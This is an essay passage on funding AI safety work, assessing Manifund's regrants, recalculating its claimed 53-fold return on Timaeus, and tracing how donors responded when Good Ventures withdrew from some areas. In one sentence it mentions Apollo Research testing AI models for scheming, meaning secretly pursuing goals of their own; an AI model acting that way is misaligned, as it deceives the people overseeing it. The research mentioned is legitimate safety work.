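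One commenter on Manifund's article suggested making this routine. If a small funder gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient later gave it $500,000, the project would use $50,000 to repay the small funder. Small donors would then have a reason to back projects that they expect Coefficient to like. SFF does something similar for its Speculators, but a private donor can't count on repayment without agreeing on it with the grantee and checking that the large funder allows it. The donor should also ask to see the approval in writing, because some donors have wrongly counted on the Long-Term Future Fund's approval.

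## Track records of early small grants

Deciding quickly helps only if the donor picks good projects. Advocates of individual giving say small donors can do this because they know promising people who don't yet have a record that a foundation could check. Nobody has tracked how such donors' choices turned out. The closest evidence comes from regrantors, who also decide alone but spend other people's money. Manifund has run an AI safety regranting programme every year since 2023, and in 2026, while raising money for another year, it reviewed some of its best early grants.

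### How regrantors found five grantees

The most celebrated grant went to Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. In August 2023 it was a proposed six-month project with no other funding, and four regrantors gave it $143,000. The main regrantor was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and Ryan Kidd of MATS also contributed. According to Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Hubinger had mentored the project's leader, Jesse Hoogland, at MATS. But part of the case for Timaeus was public. Manifund's page for the proposal cites a published research plan and a summit that about 180 people had attended, mostly online. Timaeus raised $455,000 from SFF that autumn and $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, the group with the $160 million grant.

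Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. They had shared a house for a couple of months, and Becker had heard Long wonder whether to ask an AI company for a desk and access to its models. According to the project page, Long's *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Becker thought interviews and job applications were taking up nearly half of Long's time, so he paid for 120 hours of research at $60 an hour. He admitted that Long didn't strictly need the money and that he himself lacked expertise in the subject. Long finished a paper on what AI models' reports about themselves might reveal, and a year later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". But he already had a PhD from New York University,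 had led a research group at Oxford and was working on the paper before Becker paid him. A foundation could also have recognised his promise, though it might not have thought of funding him for five weeks.

Austin Chen, who works at Manifund, gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia without personally knowing its founder, Johnny Lin. Lin, a former Apple engineer, had built a game in which players guessed what individual neurons in a language model respond to. Chen gives his reasons in Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. He knew web apps and could see that this one was very well made, but he had little idea whether it would help AI safety. Chen was right about Lin's skill, although Lin later dropped the game. Lin turned the site into a tool for researchers who study the inner workings of AI models, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic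 now use it.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, received $38,000 from Becker and Hubinger in 2023 and 2024. Becker, a long-time listener, couldn't understand why something so good was running on $35,000 a year. According to his account in Manifund's *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*, he called the host, Jordan Schneider, who told him that philanthropists were nervous about China. He also learned that Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser was enthusiastic about ChinaTalk but too busy to consider a grant that small. Becker then consulted a China specialist and a senior researcher, who were both in favour. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff and funding from Coefficient, and it covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media did.

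The largest of the five grants, $335,000 to Apollo Research, was also the least early. Tristan Hume, a researcher at Anthropic, had been impressed by the work that Apollo's co-founder Marius Hobbhahn did at MATS. Other funders presumably had been too, since Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* lists a grant of $1,535,480 from June 2023, and Apollo told the regrantors that it had about $500,000 more from SFF. It could already pay its team for about a year and wanted money for three more hires. In Manifund's *Apollo Research*, Apollo complained that several funders had held back because they expected someone else to fill its funding gap. Apollo has since grown to about 40 people and tests AI models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals of their own. Manifund concedes that this grant is less exciting than the others because Apollo already had $2 million from other funders.

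### The 53-fold return

Manifund also calculates what its regrantors would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all donors in 2023. Manifund credits it with 20 percent of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times what it raised. At that multiple, the regrantors' $143,000 would have become $7.6 million. Manifund had spent $5.2 million on regranting in total, so it concludes that this one grant more than paid for the whole programme.

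The answer changes a great deal with small changes to the assumptions.

| Version of the calculation | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|
| Manifund's | $7.6m |
| Counting only the unconditional part of Resolution's grant | $5.2m |
| Letting each later year's donors buy a 20 percent stake | $3.9m |
| Giving Timaeus 10 percent of the credit for Resolution | $3.8m |
| Stopping at the end of 2025 | $0.8m |

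The second row relies on NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*, which reports that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring targets and computing needs. The third row corrects for dilution, which shrinks early investors' stakes when a start-up sells new shares. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sells the same percentage of itself every year but leaves out the effect on earlier donors. If Timaeus sells 20 percent a year, three more years of fundraising reduce the regrantors' stake to about half its original size.

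The 20 percent credit is also a guess. Manifund thinks it is conservative, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. But Coefficient Giving's description of Resolution calls it a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving and doesn't mention Timaeus. The last row uses only the $3.5 million that Timaeus received from Coefficient in 2025. Less than a year before the merger, the same method would have valued the regrantors' stake at about a sixth of the programme's cost, so the conclusion depends on a single decision by Coefficient.

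All of these versions divide the credit by how much each donor gave, so they don't show what would have happened without the regrants. Timaeus had already applied to SFF, and Richardson, who worked at Manifund, thinks it would probably have raised its later money anyway. Hoogland is "pretty sure" the regrants helped, because other funders could see who was backing him. Suppose the regrants only brought the work forward by three months. If a year's delay reduces a project's value by 30 percent, as in the earlier illustration, a three-month delay reduces it by about 8.5 percent. That share of $32 million is $2.7 million, which is 19 times what the regrantors gave but about half of what the programme cost.

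Even the $2.7 million estimate measures money raised, not the benefit of spending it. Coefficient's $160 million is the cost of Resolution's research, and Coefficient could have spent it on something else. If the research is 1.5 times as valuable as the next-best use of the money, the gain on Timaeus's $32 million share is $16 million, and the three-month head start is worth about $1.4 million. If the research is only equally valuable, there is no gain. Some of the 53-fold growth also reflects richer funders, since Coefficient made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026.

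Given these figures, funding Timaeus may still have been an excellent use of $143,000, but whether regranting as a whole was worth $5.2 million depends on the other grants.

### The other regrants

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors to 201 projects, totaling $5.1 million. Besides the five grantees above, the 2026 review praises grants to Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, and to a benchmark that tests AI models for dangerous knowledge. These seven make up about 3 percent of the projects and 15 percent of the money. Manifund chose them with hindsight, having an AI model rank past regrants by how well they had turned out and then featuring six of the top eight.

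Manifund argues that because giving depends on a few big hits, looking at some successes can prove the programme's value. This is partly right, because if one grant did more good than the whole programme cost, it doesn't matter that many others achieved nothing, unless some of them did serious harm. But the case then depends on measuring that one grant correctly. The list of regrants gives amounts and often the regrantor's reasons, but no outcomes. Some grantees post updates on their own pages, including bad news. Manifund's *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), about a later grant to Timaeus, lists papers from the work and one planned project the group never did.

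The closest thing to a list of disappointments is from 2025, when Richardson described three regrants that he thought fitted the programme less well.

- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, which Richardson worried might speed up AI progress.
- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, the organisation he directs.
- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group that already had several funders and whose leaders were fairly inexperienced. Gleave replied that SaferAI couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money and that few other policy groups had made any headway in the EU.

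Together these three got nearly four times as much as Timaeus did in 2023. Manifund didn't call them bad grants, and it is too early to say how much good they did. Chen noticed that all three were large grants from a single, very busy regrantor to an organisation that already had plenty of money. By then Manifund was moving to more regrantors with smaller budgets. About half of the 146 grants in the next cycle were for $5,000 or less, but the largest sum, $365,000, went to Forethought, which Coefficient and Longview were also recommending to donors.

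### Records that include failures

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who later became a regrantor, reviewed grants more systematically in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). He looked up every grant from two of the fund's rounds at least two years after the money went out, except five, worth $195,000, that he left out because of conflicts of interest. The remaining 23 averaged about $35,000.

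| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 23 grants, 11 (48 percent) did at least as well as expected. If all six unclear cases were successes, the figure would be 74 percent. Sempere relied mostly on quick internet searches. When he followed up on some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing, he found they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also rated results against expectations, which he had to infer. He rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, as more successful than expected because the average number of views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere couldn't tell whether any viewers had become researchers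 or donors.

Sempere at first found this success rate a little disappointing, but thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks. He also noticed that grantees who had already done similar work did significantly better. This is some evidence against the idea that donors should look for people with no track record, but not against funding people who have shown their ability in ways a foundation hasn't seen.

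Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion about his own grants. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reviews 73 grants from two rounds, which totaled about $3 million and were mostly unrelated to AI. Two grantees returned the money. At least 17 sent no new update, and for two of these Alexander couldn't find any trace of the project. He was disappointed that people with strong credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. One of the best results came from an animal welfare group that Open Philanthropy already funded. When Alexander had liked an idea but doubted that it would lead to anything, his doubts were nearly always right.

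Alexander's favourite AI safety grant supports the case for local knowledge much better. A veteran Australian lobbyist often commented on his blog, and Alexander funded a first attempt at an organisation in Australia. It later became Good Ancestors, under new leaders, and was the only nonprofit to give oral evidence to an Australian Senate inquiry into AI. Alexander thinks its work alone goes a substantial way towards justifying the money he spent on all his grants. But he is wary of this judgment, because lobbyists are good at sounding successful. Some grantmakers had told him about a lobbying group that looked excellent but might be doing more harm than good by drawing attention away from better ones.

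Another of Alexander's successes is Manifold, a prediction market that he helped start with $20,000. The Long-Term Future Fund also supported Manifold. In the fund's grant round-up, *April 2023* (2023), one of its managers praised the team but had become "more confused" about what the grant had achieved. Manifold's founders went on to start Manifund. Alexander could therefore claim some credit for Manifold, Manifund, and Manifund's grant to Timaeus, while Manifund's regrantors also claim credit for Timaeus. Adding up such claims would count the same success several times.

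Alexander estimated his programme's value by treating the grants as investments. The start-ups among his grantees were worth about $50 million, and an early investor might own 5 percent of that, or $2.5 million. Start-ups received about a fifth of the grants, so if the charities did equally well, their grants would be worth another $10 million. This method is somewhat better than Manifund's, since investors pay for what they expect a company to earn. But there is no evidence that the charities did as well as the start-ups, and Alexander presents the figure only as a sanity check.

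The longest record is that of people who gave their own money. From 2000 to 2010, large donors were rare, and small ones supplied a substantial part of the budget of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A writer looking back in 2018 thought the institute's early research had mattered less than the people it drew into AI safety, many of them through the website LessWrong. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also gave Nick Bostrom years to build the reputation that helped his 2014 book *Superintelligence* reach a wide audience. GiveWell's professional staff looked informally at the Singularity Institute in 2012, came to a negative view and declined to back it, though it turned out to be influential.

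The 2018 review was a first attempt based on rough timelines, and it covered only organisations that survived. It didn't try to judge whether their influence had been good. Nor does it show that the early donors foresaw that influence, which the writer thought would have been difficult. These donors stood out because hardly anyone else was giving, so *q*, the chance in the earlier formula that another funder would have filled the gap, was close to 0. It was much higher for Apollo in 2023, when two institutions had already paid for its first year.

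### Knowing people and having little money

These records are reasonable evidence that knowing a field or its people helps a funder find good projects early, but much weaker evidence on whether being small helps. Manifund's regrantors have had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000, and most work in AI safety. Hubinger and Hume were at Anthropic, and Hendrycks and Gleave ran safety organisations. The closest to an ordinary small donor is Marcus Abramovitch, who ran a crypto fund so that he could donate his earnings. He contributed to Timaeus and Apollo, both times alongside Hubinger.

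A large funder can use the same knowledge by giving insiders a budget, as SFF does with its Speculators. Insiders also tend to know one another. Manifund says many of its 2025 regrantors began as its grantees, including Hobbhahn of Apollo. This weakens the argument that scattered donors will reach people grantmakers have never met.

ChinaTalk is the best evidence that being small is itself an advantage. A large funder knew about ChinaTalk and liked it, but the funder's grantmaker had no time for a request that small. Long's five weeks of pay are another example. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000, because everyone notices a few good opportunities through their own work and friends. That is plausible, and it implies that a person's advantage shrinks once they have funded those few. But it supports giving many people small budgets,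 whether or not the money is their own.

The difference may matter less as AI company employees sell their shares. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies and had good judgment but little money they could spend. It now wants such people to pay for part of their own regranting budgets, which would make them donors too.

Some regrants also raised conflicts of interest. Hubinger was advising Timaeus by the time it launched publicly that autumn, and Hendrycks funded his own organisation. Becker publicly disclosed his connection to Long and explained his reasoning, so others could at least give that reasoning less weight. Private donors usually have no reason to write down their connections or reasoning.

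### Donors without local knowledge

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) says he believes donors should give where they have local knowledge. He tells them to be most excited about work that they understand and others find hard to assess. Such gifts are more likely to provide money that a project wouldn't otherwise get, and they avoid adverse selection if the donor knows that others passed only because they had never heard of the project. Mowshowitz has recommended grants for SFF three times, and says he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application even when he worked well beyond the required hours.

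This advice is discouraging for a donor who knows nobody in AI safety. Mowshowitz suggests comparing notes with people the donor trusts, and spending only as much time on research as the size of the gift justifies. He thinks regranting organisations are a reasonable choice for small donors, though he worries about donors handing too many decisions to large institutions. He also lists charities with his confidence in each. The list starts with his own organisation, and he discloses long friendships and a board connection with his top recommendation.

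Donors can also get local knowledge from outside AI safety. Chen used experience as a web developer to judge Neuronpedia, and Becker discovered ChinaTalk by listening to it. A documentary maker or a former congressional aide may be able to judge some proposals better than a grantmaker who trained as a machine learning researcher. But donors have little reason to expect to do better than a professional unless they know something about the project that a professional reading the application wouldn't.

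Manifund recommends giving through a regrantor to people who donate at least $50,000 a year but don't know the field well, and asks them to add 5 percent for Manifund's own costs. Choosing a regrantor by past successes is hard, because a single famous grant is only weak evidence of skill. The 22 regrantors have made about 15 grants each on average. Suppose 5 percent of an ordinary regrantor's grants become striking successes, and 10 percent of an excellent one's. After 15 grants, the ordinary regrantor has a 54 percent chance of at least one such success, and the excellent one has a 79 percent chance.

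Donors can also add to a grant after reading the regrantor's reasons. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* reports that in 2023 Dylan Mavrides gave $25,000 of his own money to complete the minimum budget of a project that Abramovitch had begun funding. Five smaller gifts, totalling $4,820, covered the rest of Long's request. Most comments by regrantors are enthusiastic, so enthusiasm alone isn't much help. Becker's comment on ChinaTalk was more useful because he listed his doubts, explained how he had checked each one and said whom he had asked. He hoped ChinaTalk would get at least $50,000 through Manifund. The regrantors gave $38,000 over the following year, so a reader with $10,000 and no contacts in the field could have helped fill the gap.

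## Natural experiments: when the largest funder withdrew

In 2024, Good Ventures suddenly stopped funding several kinds of work for reasons that it said had nothing to do with their value. This makes its withdrawal something like a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. If individuals are good at filling the gaps left by large funders, the affected groups should have recovered largely through individual gifts.

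### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It also paused its plans to enter new causes. It said it had expanded too quickly and that every new area took up its leaders' time. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy, made the decision, and it hoped other donors would take over some of the work.

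The sums were small for Good Ventures. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, estimated that it gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, and 5 percent of that is $30 million. Most of the abandoned areas he knew of were related to animals, so AI safety probably lost much less than $30 million a year.

Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the areas it was withdrawing from. In the comments on *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* (2024), a self-described small donor asked for one because it would show small donors where money was now short. Other commenters named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds (research on whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally).

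Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a fuller list for AI safety in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2025, first posted in December 2024). The list includes many Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high school students, and work on problems that would remain even if AI were aligned, such as digital minds. It also covers the rationality community, a movement that grew up around the website LessWrong. Lightcone, which runs the site, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are part of that community.

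Moskovitz said in the comments that energy, attention, stress and political influence limited him more than money did, and that he had cut areas where he had little conviction and expected a lot of trouble. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time but wasn't convinced it was a better use of money than helping chickens or pigs, and he wanted someone who felt strongly about it to take over. He worried that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on their makers. He also felt responsible for grantees he couldn't all know, and he no longer wanted that responsibility for the rationality community, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

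Habryka thinks reputation mattered more than this suggests. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast episode that its hosts called one-sided, he argued that a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Moskovitz objected to calling all of these concerns "PR", but he accepted Habryka's report that the decision had a chilling effect on the staff. If grantmakers also avoided projects close to the forbidden areas, the field lost more funding than the announced percentages imply.

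For a small donor, the funder's reasons for withdrawing matter more than the amount withdrawn. If a funder rejects a project because it is tired of defending the field, the rejection reveals little about that project, so adverse selection is weaker than usual. Some remains, because a funder's low conviction is partly an opinion about how valuable the work is.

Money may not have been the main shortage for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't want to fund this work, but said that other donors had millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, available for it. He said his team had searched for years and found only a few projects above its bar. Habryka replied that the team didn't know most of the people who could do such work, and that founders are less likely to start a group if they know the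 largest funder won't support it. Both explanations fit a shortage of good applications. If Muehlhauser is right, a donor with $10,000 and no contacts on the political right can't do much about that shortage, though one who knows a capable founder might.

### The view from inside a grant round

Todd estimated that groups in the affected categories, along with others that Good Ventures funded only partly or not at all, had recently had access to only about 25 percent of the available philanthropic money. He also estimated that they had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups in SFF's latest round.

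Todd was a recommender in that round. Recommenders read the applications and, for each group, draw a curve showing how much good they think another dollar would do there. As Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, they then take turns giving to the best remaining opportunity on their curves. The bar for funding is in effect the value, on a recommender's curves, of the last dollar given before the money runs out. Todd could therefore see how good the plans SFF left unfunded were, which an outsider can't. But he could only judge from outside how high the bar was for groups with access to Good Ventures, and he published no calculation.

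He says the 25 percent is a guess, but it fits his other figures. He put Good Ventures' share of AI safety philanthropy at over half and said that groups it supports often get 80 percent of their money from it, which would leave everyone else supplying between 20 and 50 percent.

The two estimates also fit together fairly well. If doubling the spending halves the value of another dollar, groups with a quarter of the money would face a bar four times higher. Todd's range is lower, perhaps because SFF and others had already moved money to the groups that Good Ventures wouldn't fund.

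SFF's behaviour supports the claim that good projects were short of money. It had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in the round but gave more than $19 million because the applications were so good. It then listed groups that would have received more if it had given another $5 million or $10 million, though Todd warned that recommenders had thought less carefully about those amounts. Mowshowitz, another recommender in the 2024 round, had the same impression. In 2021 he had managed to fund everything he thought worthwhile, but *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes "an embarrassment of riches" and more than twice as many applications.

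Some of that change had nothing to do with Good Ventures. AI safety had grown quickly since the release of ChatGPT, and nearly every applicant wanted to expand. That would have raised the funding bar for everyone, so the overspending alone doesn't show that the withdrawal caused the shortage. Todd's ratio is better evidence because it compares groups with and without access to Good Ventures' money, but it depends on one person's judgment.

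If the ratio is right, a project just below the raised bar was worth up to 1.5 to 3 times as much per dollar as one at the ordinary bar, and Good Ventures was unlikely to fund it. Small donors do well under those conditions. One reader commented that Todd's post had convinced them to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares so that they could donate quickly.

Todd also encouraged smaller donors to act like angel investors by finding new organisations that need less than $250,000 and passing them to Open Philanthropy to expand. This advice fits poorly with his main argument, because a donor who starts a group in a category that Good Ventures has left can't expect Good Ventures to take over the funding. The donor may have to keep paying or find another wealthy supporter.

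### What happened to the groups

Lightcone Infrastructure is the best-known case. Besides LessWrong, it runs the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss AI alignment, and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Mowshowitz put the cost at about $3 million a year, some of which the venue earns back. He made Lightcone the top recommendation in his 2025 list, despite his personal ties to it.

Lightcone's money troubles began before the withdrawal. The posts collected under *Lightcone Infrastructure* include a public appeal from June 2023, and Habryka says Open Philanthropy had already stopped funding all of its work except LessWrong. The 2024 decision ended the remaining support. Todd described a "major funding shortfall" that December, and Lightcone appealed to the public again in 2024 and 2025. It was still operating in July 2026, when it launched a new funding platform, though one of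 Mowshowitz's readers said it always seemed close to bankruptcy.

A successful annual fundraiser doesn't show that small donors kept a group alive, because much of the money may have come from a few large gifts. Suppose a group needs $2 million and raises it from one person who gives $1 million and about 1,450 people who give $690 each, the average gift to Longview's public fund in 2025. The group would depend on the one large donor as much as on all the others combined. To credit small donors with Lightcone's survival, we would need to know how much of its income came from small gifts and whether its larger donors would have given more without them.

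At the Center for AI Safety, another large funder, SFF, clearly replaced Good Ventures. The center wasn't receiving money from Open Philanthropy when Todd wrote. In the 2024 round, SFF gave $1.1 million to the center and $1.6 million to its political arm, together about 14 percent of the round. A $10,000 gift would have added less than half a percent to that. The center was still active in 2026, when it advised on SFF's grants.

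Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lost support in several of the areas abandoned by Good Ventures, which had paid for much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. The most secure replacement again came from another foundation, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund, which promised to sustain the work on insects through 2026. Other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities also raised some money for research on digital minds, but received no long-term commitments.

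Foundations can be unreliable replacements. Todd cited the Navigation Fund as a sign that new donors were arriving in AI safety. According to Manifund, the fund once announced it would give the field $20 million a year, but this seems not to have happened, and the announcement is no longer on its website.

The director of the Center for AI Policy, which advocated for AI safety laws in Washington, complained that he never found out what the large funders expected the group to achieve for $2 million, such as how many bills it should have influenced or how many officials it should have met. He also looked up the grantmaking staff of five large AI safety funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism. As an unhappy applicant, he may not be impartial, and experience at a conventional foundation may not help much in such an unusual field. But if his count is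 right, five refusals from these funders are weaker evidence against a group than five independent refusals would be. Unless the funders give their reasons, a small donor can't tell whether they found a flaw in the group or prefer research to lobbying.

None of these histories shows how much good the groups did, because a mediocre organisation can survive for years on loyal supporters and a good one can close when its main donor loses interest. Groups that closed quietly, or that nobody started because the money had gone, are also much harder to find than groups that appealed for help and survived. Habryka would reject survival as a test of how much good a group does, since he believes Open Philanthropy's well-funded portfolio does more harm than good.

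### Moskovitz pays through other people

In 2024, one commenter suggested that Good Ventures give a large endowment to an independent regrantor, so that it could support unusual work without answering for each grant. Moskovitz said he had once proposed this himself, but his staff convinced him that critics would blame him anyway. In 2019, for example, he funded a group that later supported San Francisco's controversial district attorney, Chesa Boudin. Many people in the city held Moskovitz responsible, although the grant was for unrelated work and he hadn't voted for Boudin.

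Two years later, Moskovitz was funding grants that other people recommended through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF's 2026 main round recommended $63.13 million, more than twice the top of its estimate of $14 million to $28 million. In 2025 it had recommended $34.33 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was the only funder. In 2026 Tallinn supplied $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million, so practically all of the growth came from Moskovitz.

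He also joined Lightcone Commons, the platform that Lightcone launched in July 2026. This was a considerable change, because Habryka says Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for the development of Lightspeed Grants, his earlier programme meant to help more donors give alongside Tallinn, and had discouraged him from working on it. Lightcone Commons uses the same technology as Lightspeed Grants. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) lists the tentative funders of the first round.

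| Funder | Pledge | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10m | 41% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5m | 21% |
| Anonymous donor | at least $3m | 12% |
| Another anonymous donor | at least $2m | 8% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2m | 8% |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2m | 8% |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 | 0.8% |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 | 0.4% |

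The last two pledges are within a small donor's range, and Telleen-Lawton won the first donor lottery. The two pledges together make up about 1 percent of the total. Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on another $10 million from other funders. The other listed pledges came to $14.3 million, so the condition would still have been met without the two individuals but not without Moskovitz.

The platform does give smaller donors some protection from funging, because funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. If Tallinn, with $10 million, and a donor with $100,000 both want to give a project $202,000, Tallinn pays $200,000 and the donor pays $2,000, so neither gains by waiting for the other. The donor can give the remaining $98,000 to projects that Tallinn doesn't want to fund and that would otherwise get nothing. A donor whose preferences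 match Tallinn's exactly only makes the shared budget 1 percent bigger.

The platform charges donors a 3 percent fee, and evaluators receive another 2 percent of any money that follows their recommendations. Habryka suggests spending about 10 hours choosing which evaluators to trust, or about 50 hours choosing projects directly. If an hour is worth $100, fees and time would cost someone giving $50,000 about $3,500 (7 percent of the gift) if they follow evaluators, or $6,500 (13 percent) if they choose projects themselves.

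By 1 November 2026, Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45 million in its first round, up from the $15 million to $25 million that Habryka had predicted at the launch. It hadn't published the results, and its website no longer showed what most of the funders were giving. The original pledges add up to about $24 million, so it is unclear who supplied the rest.

### Whether the gap has closed

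These arrangements remove some of the limits that Moskovitz complained about in 2024. Evaluators do the investigating, which takes less of his attention, and other funders share the cost and the criticism, as he had said he wanted. Funders in Lightcone Commons also can't block each other's grants, so Tallinn can support a project even if Moskovitz is uncomfortable with it.

But Moskovitz still controls his own money, because a funder on the platform can exclude any type of grantee and change the allocation until the round ends. The company that carries out SFF's grants also declined some of the 2026 recommendations because of possible harm. Nothing suggests that Moskovitz asked for this, but it means that moving money from a foundation to a grant round doesn't remove worries about controversial grantees. The totals also don't show how much of his $29 million went to the kinds of work that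 Good Ventures had stopped funding.

Good Ventures has also partly reversed its decision. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds, as well as more right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, case by case. The announcement didn't mention the rationality community, high school outreach or invertebrates. Macroscopic also lists the welfare of AI systems among its priorities, so a small donor interested in digital minds is now much less likely to be the only funder than in 2024.

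Todd predicted that other donors would probably cover the most pressing gaps better within a couple of years, which would make early gifts especially valuable. He seems to have been right about charities that appeal to SFF's recommenders. Suppose a dollar given to a project does twice as much good as a large funder's last dollar, and the chance that someone else would fund the project rises from 10 to 50 percent. If any money the gift frees up for other funders does as much good as the large funder's last dollar, the value of each dollar given falls from 1.9 to 1.5 times that of the last dollar. The project is still a good choice, but a donor who supported it in 2024 did more good per dollar.

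Recommenders haven't run out of projects, however. SFF published another list of unfunded opportunities after its 2025 round. In 2026, Mowshowitz and his fellow recommenders considered more than 200 applications, even after SFF had filtered out those without an initial endorsement. He would have been happy for his choices to receive "vastly more money" than the round had available. He wrote this before SFF announced the $63 million, so some of those projects may since have been funded. Recommenders who like a field will also nearly always find more to fund in it.

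The remaining funding gap is probably largest for groups that neither Good Ventures nor the evaluators in these rounds favour. Todd's list included more than 20 think tanks outside the United States, many of which don't want to seem under American influence. He suggested that donors elsewhere support groups in their own countries, and said that some opportunities in China are open only to Chinese citizens. Moskovitz's return does little for such groups, which need other donors.

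## Experiments on judging proposals

Donors who support groups that no large funder likes have to judge proposals themselves or find someone else who can. People who advise donors to defer to professional grantmakers assume that the professionals would judge proposals much better. No experiment seems to have given AI safety grantmakers and ordinary donors the same applications and compared their choices. The closest evidence comes from a test in which safety researchers compared research proposals, and from studies of peer review and crowdfunding.

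### What a professional check adds

A careful amateur can learn something about a project's promise by reading the proposal, but how well the applicants would run it often depends on facts they leave out. In an 80,000 Hours example that blends several real cases, an applicant's last project fell apart because they screamed at their subordinates. They have since had anger management training and seem to get along with their new team. A grantmaker who calls former colleagues will hear about the screaming, and then has to decide how much it still matters and how to monitor the grant.

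Professionals who have read hundreds of applications can also compare groups that are trying to solve nearly the same problem. An amateur who sees only one of five such groups can't tell whether it is the best or the fourth best. Grantmakers sometimes improve projects, too. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient Giving, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy add a fellowship in practical policy skills to its research. The institute had already considered this, but went ahead because of his advice and the grant.

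Most of this comes from better access to information, but a professional with all of that information could still judge badly. The experts whom grantmakers consult sometimes disagree, so grantmakers have to decide whom to trust.

### Grants without a scoring sheet

The director of the Center for AI Policy complained that funders never told him what they expected for $2 million. He also said the main AI safety funders assess policy grants without written scoring criteria. He had spent five years helping to run funding competitions for homelessness services. In those competitions, a rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever couldn't be counted, and the final scores were public.

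His own rejections were very different. Open Philanthropy praised his group's policy ideas but doubted its political skills, and said the group's lobbying record didn't meet the especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups. It gave no scores or benchmarks. Longview said only that its donors couldn't fund every promising opportunity, and the Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter. One SFF recommender admitted to relying mainly on what people in Washington had said, so a small donor who defers to that recommender is mostly relying on those people's opinions.

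He also argued that these grantmakers get too little feedback to improve. A malaria funder can see whether cases fall, but someone who funds a paper on AI policy may never learn whether it made a catastrophe less likely. This is the more serious objection to deferring to them, because experience doesn't help much if nobody finds out which decisions were right.

In response, one funder worried that groups would chase the measure, for instance by booking hundreds of meetings with junior congressional staff. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and said his fund deliberately chose managers with different principles. Another had once liked the idea of estimating how much each project reduced the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think such estimates were too hard to get right. Funders did use some formal methods. Open Philanthropy published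 a list of considerations, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers gave each application a number, and Longview attached quantitative predictions to the grants it recommended.

The critic was a rejected applicant whose group had just run out of money, and he wanted funders to move money from research to advocacy, his own line of work. But he sent a draft to all five funders, and by his account their corrections didn't change his main point, so his description is probably accurate. His remedy is more doubtful, because the effect of a briefing on a senator's later vote is harder to measure than a number of apartments.

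He also suggested that mid-sized donors hire their own analyst for about $50,000 per grant round. He thought this might start to make sense with a budget of $100,000, if the analyst's choices did twice as much good. With that budget, the donor would only break even, because half the money would go to the analyst. A donor with $250,000 would come out well ahead, but very few small donors give that much.

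### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

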